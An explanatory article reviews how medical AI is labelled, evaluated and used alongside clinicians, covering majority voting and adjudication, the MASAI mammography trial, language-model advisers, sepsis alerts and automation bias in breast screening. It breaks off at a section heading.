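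### When a majority vote helps

Majority voting works by cancelling out individual mistakes. Suppose three graders each judge 80% of films correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of films, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such graders, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

If all graders misread the same 20% of films, the majority is right on 80%, however many graders vote. In practice, graders' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. If all graders misread the same 10% of films, make independent errors on the rest, and are each still right on 80% overall, a majority of three is right on 86.9%. Adding more graders cannot raise this above 90%.

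Some medical images seem to mislead nearly everybody. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of image network on a public collection of skin-lesion images and found 823 that all five got wrong. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, all five would have got about three images wrong at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

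When most of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis, it matched the reference standard for 45 of 152 hard images (30%) and 49 of 74 easy ones (66%). Biopsies had confirmed nearly all the reference diagnoses that the researchers could trace, so wrong reference labels are unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the images were blurred. A developer who used the panel's majority vote as the label would have mislabelled about 70% of those hard images, and nothing in the dataset would have revealed the errors.

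### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless grader as much say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each grader's reliability without knowing any of the true answers. Their method starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each film and uses these answers to estimate how often each grader misses disease and how often each raises a false alarm. It then recalculates the probability of disease for every film, giving more weight to graders with low error rates, and uses the new probabilities to estimate the error rates again. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

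For a single film, the recalculation multiplies the prior odds of disease by one ratio for each grader:

odds = prior odds × ∏ P(grader's answer | disease)/P(grader's answer | no disease)

Suppose half of all films show disease. Grader A is right 95% of the time, on diseased and healthy films alike, and graders B and C are right 70% of the time. If A calls a film diseased and the other two call it healthy, the odds of disease are 1 × (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70) × (0.30/0.70), or about 3.5, which is a probability of 78%. The estimated answer is "diseased", although two of the three graders said otherwise.

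The calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent, given the true answer. If B and C learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, their agreement raises the program's estimates of their reliability and lowers its estimate of A's, even though A is right.

The choice of method may also matter less than the mathematics suggests. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists labelled the visible features of a common skin cancer in 204 images. Three of them nearly agreed with one another on about three-quarters of the images, while the fourth nearly agreed with each of them on only about half. Majority vote and a consensus from expectation–maximisation, the family of methods that includes Dawid–Skene, still gave nearly the same labels for 200 of the 204 images, even though weighting should help when one labeller disagrees more than the others.

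### What discussion found in diabetic retinopathy

Adjudication settles a disagreement by having clinicians look at the case again. A senior clinician may decide, or the graders may discuss the case until they agree.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied the discussion method for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded a validation set of 1,958 photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to use, and then discussed every image they disagreed on. Individually, the specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases they finally agreed were moderate or worse disease, and by majority vote they had found 88.1%.

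The vote missed 25 of 210 cases, and in 22 of those 25 the majority had seen no retinopathy at all. Errors in the other direction were few, since specificity was about 99% before any discussion. If a developer had used the vote as the reference standard, most of its errors would therefore have been diseased eyes labelled healthy.

A colleague could point out many of the missed signs. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 on which their majority differed from the adjudicated grade. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved disagreement over whether a mark was disease or an artefact such as dust on the lens. The discussions also revealed that some of the retina specialists had been using a wider zone than others when they looked for signs of swelling near the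 centre of the retina, a difference in definition that a vote would not have resolved.

The adjudicated grades are still opinions. Krause and colleagues scored specialists' first readings, but those same specialists also wrote the final answers. A persuasive colleague can talk two others out of a correct reading. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a lone adjudicator's verdict should count as one more expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on labelling errors in medical text, two adjudicators judged some of the same items as a check on whether they agreed.

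Krause and colleagues reported that a small adjudicated set of 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training collection, allowed them to improve their model substantially. They used the set to choose settings such as the resolution of the input images, not to train the model's weights. The training labels came from ordinary grading of more than 1.6 million photographs. For moderate or worse disease, AUROC rose from 0.942 with an earlier model to 0.986.

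However, the new model also had more training images than the earlier one, a newer network design and much sharper input images, and it combined the outputs of ten networks. Sharper images alone raised the AUROC to 0.960. No comparison removed only the adjudicated set, so we don't know how much that set contributed to the improvement.

Adjudication probably helped by giving the developers a more accurate way to compare versions. When they tested detection of mild or worse disease against the majority vote, higher resolution seemed to improve performance by about one percentage point. Against the adjudicated grades, it raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984. Developers who had only the majority vote might reasonably have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

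### Testing a model against a doubtful answer

Suppose a two-way label, disease or no disease, is right 90% of the time, and a model is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). It appears to be 86% accurate. Other models fare differently against the same labels:

| Model | Truly right | Matches the label |
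|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the label | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats every mistake in the label | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate of these models gets the highest score. No real model copies its labellers perfectly, but a model tested against its own labellers' answers gets some of the same advantage.

Disputed cases can also hide real differences in skill. Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, each labelled by five radiologists, and took the majority label as the reference. They compared three other radiologists with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, language models that newer versions have since replaced. On the task of spotting tubes, wires and other devices, the three radiologists averaged 98% accuracy and each model 72% when the five labellers were unanimous. When the labellers split three to two, the radiologists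 fell to 67% and the models to 60% and 62%. The gap shrank from 26 points to between five and seven, mostly because the radiologists could no longer match a reference that was itself close to random.

The ranking of models can even reverse depending on whether the clinicians agreed. Across the tasks, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on films that split the clinicians and worse on those where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which is sensible provided each group is large enough. In their most striking result, Gemini 3 had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.35 for enlarged hearts on the unanimous films, against 0.70 for the radiologists, but only six of those 162 films showed an enlarged heart.

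An earlier dermatology study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024), found a similar pattern. It counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the top three suggestions. Among 1,681 patients, dermatologists beat the AI by 92% to 82% when the reference panel was unanimous, but the two were nearly level, at 62% and 63%, when all three panel members disagreed. In a second group of 587 patients, the dermatologists' lead only narrowed, from 23 points to 11.

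Clinicians often want help with patients whose signs are ambiguous, so scoring only the unanimous cases would be a poor solution. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) keep every case and weight it by the votes. If six of ten labellers call an image positive, it counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. AUROC then becomes an average over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the chance that one image is positive and the other negative.

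Lionetti and colleagues scored four image networks both ways on skin and chest X-ray tasks. On several tasks the top-ranked network changed, often to an old design called VGG-16. Rankings under the weighted score were also more stable when they resampled the labels. However, student groups had supplied the skin labels, and Lionetti and colleagues say the clinical effect of choosing models this way remains to be assessed.

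Model rankings can also depend on what clinicians look at when they label. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists in Cambridge label 650 X-rays from the images and, separately, from the written reports. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. For some diseases, the model that ranked best against one set of labels failed against the other. A hospital that picks the top-ranked product may therefore be choosing one that ranked first because of the labels used to test it.

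A model's confidence scores have the same weakness. Developers often correct an overconfident model by rescaling its outputs to match the labels in a held-out set. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which 70% of labellers would choose one category for an ambiguous group of cases and 30% would choose another. Rescaling against the majority label cut the apparent calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the error measured against the labellers' spread of answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because rescaling had made the model nearly certain about cases on which 30% of labellers would disagree with the majority.

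Rescaling against the full spread of votes reduced this error by 55% to 87% across four datasets, compared with the standard method. Two datasets contained skin images, but the researchers simulated the disagreement in those using a model of how dermatologists confuse diagnoses. The improvement still needs testing on votes from real dermatologists.

### Mistakes, missing information or real ambiguity

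How much weight disputed cases deserve depends on why clinicians disagree. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that often neither clinician is simply wrong. The paper's example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. There is no sharp boundary between normal and abnormal plasma cells, so two experienced haematologists can count the same sample differently. On this view, a model that is 94% accurate against a majority label agrees with a professional convention 94% of the time, but this doesn't establish that it is right about the disease that often. The argument is weaker where a biopsy or a later outcome can show that one of the clinicians was mistaken, as it could for most of the skin lesions in Cino and colleagues' study.

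Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, present data on why physicians disagree. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether each reply met a given criterion. The analysis covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Dawid–Skene is good at finding and discounting outlying graders, but doing so would have made little difference here.

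Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain. The rate for cases with no uncertainty was almost the same, at 13.2%. These results count against the idea that medical ambiguity drives most disagreement, and they suggest that giving labellers the patient's history could help. It wouldn't help much, though, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

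Much of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual clinicians judge the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with borderline breast changes agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench's data can't show whether this happened, because no physician judged the same case twice. About 94% of its cases had only two graders, so most disagreements were one-to-one ties. Judging a chatbot's reply also differs from diagnosing a patient, where a biopsy may eventually give an answer.

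### Which labelling practices have improved a model?

Training only on cases where labellers agree has some direct support. *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* compared copies of one network trained on different labellers' answers. The copy trained on images where two gastroenterology fellows agreed had an average F1 of 87.05 out of 100, against 84.82 for the best copy trained on one person's labels, and it needed fewer images. However, this approach excludes disputed images from training, so a good average score could conceal poor performance on borderline patients.

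The best medical evidence for training on the spread of labellers' answers is the small vocal-fold study by Matton and colleagues, in which soft labels improved calibration without clearly changing accuracy. The evidence for selecting learnable labellers comes from 60 Glasgow cases and two tests that gave very different gains. Adjudication clearly found disease that a vote had missed, which makes it the best-supported way to build a test set for retinal photographs, but Krause and colleagues left the effect of training on adjudicated labels for future work. Dawid–Skene would have given almost the same labels for basal cell carcinoma as a simple vote.

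None of these studies followed patients, so none shows that a labelling practice reduced harm. Better labels could plausibly do so. A retinal model chosen using adjudicated grades might refer people whose disease graders would have marked absent by vote, and early treatment might save their sight. To test this, researchers would need two models that differ only in their labels, and would have to use them on comparable groups of patients for long enough to count who lost vision. If the models differed by only two or three points of accuracy, as in the endoscopy comparison, the trial would have to be very large.

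## Is diagnosis safer when a clinician and an AI system work together?

The best evidence comes from breast screening, because researchers there have followed patients long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. The largest trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in which four sites in southwest Sweden randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

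### The Swedish mammography trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with two arms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe. In the other arm, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. The 7.2% of examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one.

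Radiologists in the AI arm could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the images themselves. The program flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The figures below for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

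| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

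The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading, a margin fixed in advance. The rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. An 18% increase, the worst case inside the interval, would mean about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

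The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 in the group with AI support and 93 in the group without it, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

In the AI arm, screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may still have helped. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, points out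 that MASAI measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

MASAI compares radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it tests whether the AI helps them. It had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. They clearly affected who was recalled, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision to keep false alarms down. That assumes an AI working alone would recall everyone it flagged. Its developers could set the threshold so that it recalled 2.1% of women, the same share as the radiologists did, and the trial can't show whether that group would have contained more or fewer cancers than the group the radiologists recalled.

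Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. She is right, but for the same reason the study is also not evidence that the radiologist was needed.

### A study that scored the AI alone

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, makes both comparisons. It used a paired design, with two radiologists and an AI program all reading the same women's mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then count the cancers that each combination of readers would have found.

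The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that AI plus one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that adding a radiologist to AI increased the number of cancers detected by about 6%, although both ratios are uncertain.

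This is some of the most direct evidence that a clinician adds something to a good image classifier. However, an examination went to the conference if either reader flagged it. The radiologist's role was therefore not quite oversight, because the radiologist could add examinations to the AI's list but could not remove any. The "AI alone" result also depended on human judgement, because radiologists at the conference discussed the examinations the AI flagged before any woman was recalled.

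Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads for screening mammography". Unlike MASAI, Strand's study had a result for the AI alone, which may explain why his statement sounds like the opposite of what Gommers said.

Several other programmes found more cancers with AI than without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without among 463,094 women in Germany, and a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark, where false positives fell. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*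 pools the South Korean study with the two Swedish ones but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, is a discouraging precedent. It reached US clinics in the late 1990s. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with and without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 either way. Today's programs are much better classifiers, and MASAI is a randomised trial, whereas Lehman and colleagues' study was observational. Still, the older software had become routine across the US before anyone established that it did little in ordinary use.

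### Why a better classifier may not make a better radiologist

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists alone, radiologists with AI, and AI alone. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. For each possible finding, the radiologist estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

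The AI was the 2019 CheXpert classifier, which uses only the image. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 against this standard and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists tested.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the reference standard, a small gain, but one that shows radiologists can use information the classifier never had. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined the radiologists' own readings with the AI's predictions, the AUROC rose to 0.88, higher than the AI achieved alone. The radiologists' readings therefore added useful information, but most of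 that benefit was lost when the radiologists combined the two themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the waste to two errors. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the film, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 6.

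If the two results were independent, the radiologist could multiply again and get 24 to 9, or 73%. But the AI is looking at the same patch. Suppose the two results together multiply the odds by 8 instead of 24. The correct odds are then 8 to 9, or 47%, and the AI's flag should only have doubled the odds. Agarwal and colleagues call the error of counting the same evidence twice "signal dependence neglect".

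The other error is giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. They model the radiologist's final odds as

log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds after own reading) + *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

With correct updating, both weights are 1 and the AI's ratio is adjusted for the overlap, which makes it 2 in this example. In the best-fitting model, radiologists used the ratio that ignores the overlap, with *d* at 0.88 and *b* at only 0.26. A weight of 0.26 turns a ratio of 6 into about 1.6. The table treats *d* as 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

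| How the radiologist uses the AI's flag | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 6.4 to 9 | 41% |
| Combines it correctly | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 24 to 9 | 73% |

Here the two errors partly cancel, and the radiologist ends up nearer the right answer than without the AI, but that doesn't always happen. The AI might give a middling score, which taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a patch this clear to the radiologist were pneumonia, the AI would usually have scored it higher, so the two results together have a ratio of only 3. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 31% to 25%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence would instead raise it to 40%. Giving the AI a weight of only 0.26 limits the rise to 33%, but the estimate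 should have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 22.5% of readings were of this kind, and that the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate on them. The predictions improved accuracy considerably in another 25.1%, where radiologists who treated the AI as independent would move in the right direction without overshooting. In the remaining 52.4%, such radiologists could overshoot, and accuracy got slightly worse. When each group is weighted by its share of readings, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

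The AI alone did better than AI-assisted radiologists on films where it was confident that nothing was wrong, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

Radiologists using AI did well in MASAI, however, and part of the reason may be that the AI did more than show them a number. It also determined which mammograms got a second reader. Practice may matter too. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw 50 examples of the AI's output before starting, while MASAI's radiologists used their AI for up to 20 months and could learn what happened to the women they recalled. The increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, which Hernström and colleagues suggest could reflect a learning curve.

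The experiment also has limits. Its classifier is seven years old, and its reference standard is an opinion formed with patient histories that the AI never saw. Lacking those histories put the AI at a disadvantage, so the results, if anything, understate its lead over most of the radiologists.

### Language models as advisers

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, in which physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. In late 2023, they gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The confidence interval for the model's benefit ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so a modest improvement is possible.

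In an exploratory analysis of the same few cases, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians using GPT-4 wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tried to improve how physicians and the model worked together by giving clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the model's output first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who consulted it after forming their own view scored 6.8 points higher. The earlier disappointing results were therefore probably due in part to how physicians used the model. Neither figure compares the clinicians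 with the AI alone.

Two more experiments give mixed results on whether language models help:

- *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians to decide how to treat patients in five written cases, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, puts the gain at 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and the extra time at about two minutes per case.
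- *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested physicians on radiology cases. A model's ordinary answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points over no advice, with an interval from −1.8 to 11.8, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0).

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and without trials that score newer models alone, there is no telling how the balance has shifted.

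All of these experiments used prepared cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The model read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or harmful. The software therefore checked the clinician, which reverses the usual arrangement, but the clinician still made the decisions.

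Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the language-model arm and 2.0% in the other arm. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two arms' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Serious harm was too rare to compare, with six deaths in the whole trial. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

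The model did improve the clinical officers' records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the model. The officers' responses to red alerts may help explain why patients gained so little. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 284. The trial had no arm in which the model acted alone, so it did not test how patients would have fared if officers had followed every alert. But if the panel was right, officers who were free to disregard the advice disregarded more good advice than bad.

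### What the reviews add

Sánchez's review divides the evidence by type of task. AI has helped clinicians in randomised trials of detection, such as MASAI. In one colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that highlights growths on the video raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer. For open-ended diagnosis, the review counts only the trial by Goh and colleagues and finds no benefit. This understates the evidence because the review excluded preprints, including *From Tool to Teammate*.

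Sánchez's proposed explanation is still worth taking seriously. A doctor can check a highlighted growth in a few seconds. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a physician who would have got the case wrong alone is likely to have trouble recognising that the model is right. No trial has tested this directly, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gained nothing on average from AI help even though they were reading images. However, their AI gave a probability for the whole film and did not highlight a specific finding for them to check.

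The meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that working together helped when the human alone was better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone was better. Agarwal and colleagues' results fit this, since their AI outperformed most of the radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD fits less well, because its AI alone was about as good as two radiologists together, yet adding one radiologist still seems to have raised detection. The rule for combining them probably explains this, because nobody had to weigh the AI's opinion against their own before giving a verdict.

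When clinicians in experiments are shown deliberately false AI suggestions, their accuracy can fall steeply. An average over mostly correct advice can hide that drop, so the results above are little guide to how clinicians perform when the AI is wrong.

### Alerts that a clinician has to act on

An alert for sepsis or deterioration helps a patient only if somebody responds to it. The strongest evidence that such warnings can save lives comes from a randomised trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. An AI program read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and predicted who was at high risk of dying. In one group, the patient's physician received the program's report and a warning; in the other, the physician received neither. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the first group had died, compared with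 4.3% in the second, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients the program had classed as high risk, which is the pattern we would expect if the warnings caused it.

This trial compares physicians who use AI with physicians who don't. Its result may not apply to sepsis models, because an electrocardiogram is a single recording, whereas a sepsis model uses measurements taken over hours or days.

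The best-known outcome study for sepsis is observational. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals that used TREWS, an alert system that prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss suspected sepsis. TREWS had flagged all of these patients before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

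Nobody assigned the quick confirmations at random. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 700 are on well-staffed wards where 12% die, and 300 are on short-staffed wards where 18% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts quickly on the well-staffed wards and 40% on the short-staffed ones. Mortality will then be 13.1% among patients with a quick confirmation and 15.4% among the rest, a 15% relative reduction due entirely to staffing. Adjustment removes such a difference only if the hospital has recorded its cause. Confounding can also hide a real benefit, because clinicians may be quickest to confirm sepsis in the patients who look sickest.

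Even without confounding, the TREWS study would not show whether oversight makes the alert safer. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study does not show what happens without one, and no patient received treatment based on the alert alone.

Hospitals have good reason not to let an alert start treatment by itself. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct. If the alerts had started antibiotics automatically, about seven patients without sepsis would have received them for every one who had it. A blood test carries much less risk, so a hospital could randomise alerts, with some triggering the test immediately and others only after a clinician agrees. Comparing the two groups would show how many needless tests the clinician's confirmation prevents and how many cases of sepsis it delays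 or misses.

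## How often do clinicians catch the AI system's mistakes?

Asking a clinician to confirm an alert makes it safer only if the clinician notices when the alert is wrong. This is hard because the AI's answer can change how the clinician looks at the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, an idea Sánchez traces to aviation research. In diagnosis, it can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or overlook a disease that the AI did not flag.

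AI errors are infrequent in ordinary practice, so researchers measuring how often clinicians catch them usually collect cases the AI got wrong or make up wrong advice themselves.

### Cancers the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, took the first approach. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's detection software, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. Pathology results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

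The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors in the set. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms for 14 of the 20 healthy women.

On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of these cancers alone, so most were visible to an experienced reader. With the software, the typical reader found only five or six.

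On the 14 false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though a mark on a healthy breast might be expected to make a reader more suspicious. The scores may explain the rise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her images without the software, but only two did with it. The study counts any mark on a healthy woman as a false alarm, but a reader who sees a score of 35 out of 100 may conclude that the spot is probably harmless. If so, the readers in these cases reached the right answer by following the software rather than resisting it.

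Another possible explanation is that the readers were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study can't rule this out because no group read the mammograms twice without AI. But it probably doesn't fully explain the results, because sensitivity fell much more on missed cancers than specificity rose on false alarms.

The eye-tracking results are weaker than the headline figures. On cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for images with no marks, they paused about 11 times instead of 12. On false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie attributes these shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false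 alarms. Where the software was right, the readers' fixations did not change.

In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret the first result as "reduced search effort". But one fewer pause seems a small change compared with four or five more missed cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

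Hall also lists limits the researchers acknowledge: software from a single vendor, few healthy cases that the software had left unmarked, and readers with little experience of AI. The software was also wrong about 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and it isn't obvious which way this affects the result. Readers who notice repeated errors may grow more careful, while those who haven't seen an error for months may stop looking for one. The figure of 39% shows that automation bias can be large, but it is not an estimate of how often screening programmes miss cancers.

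### When the AI is usually right

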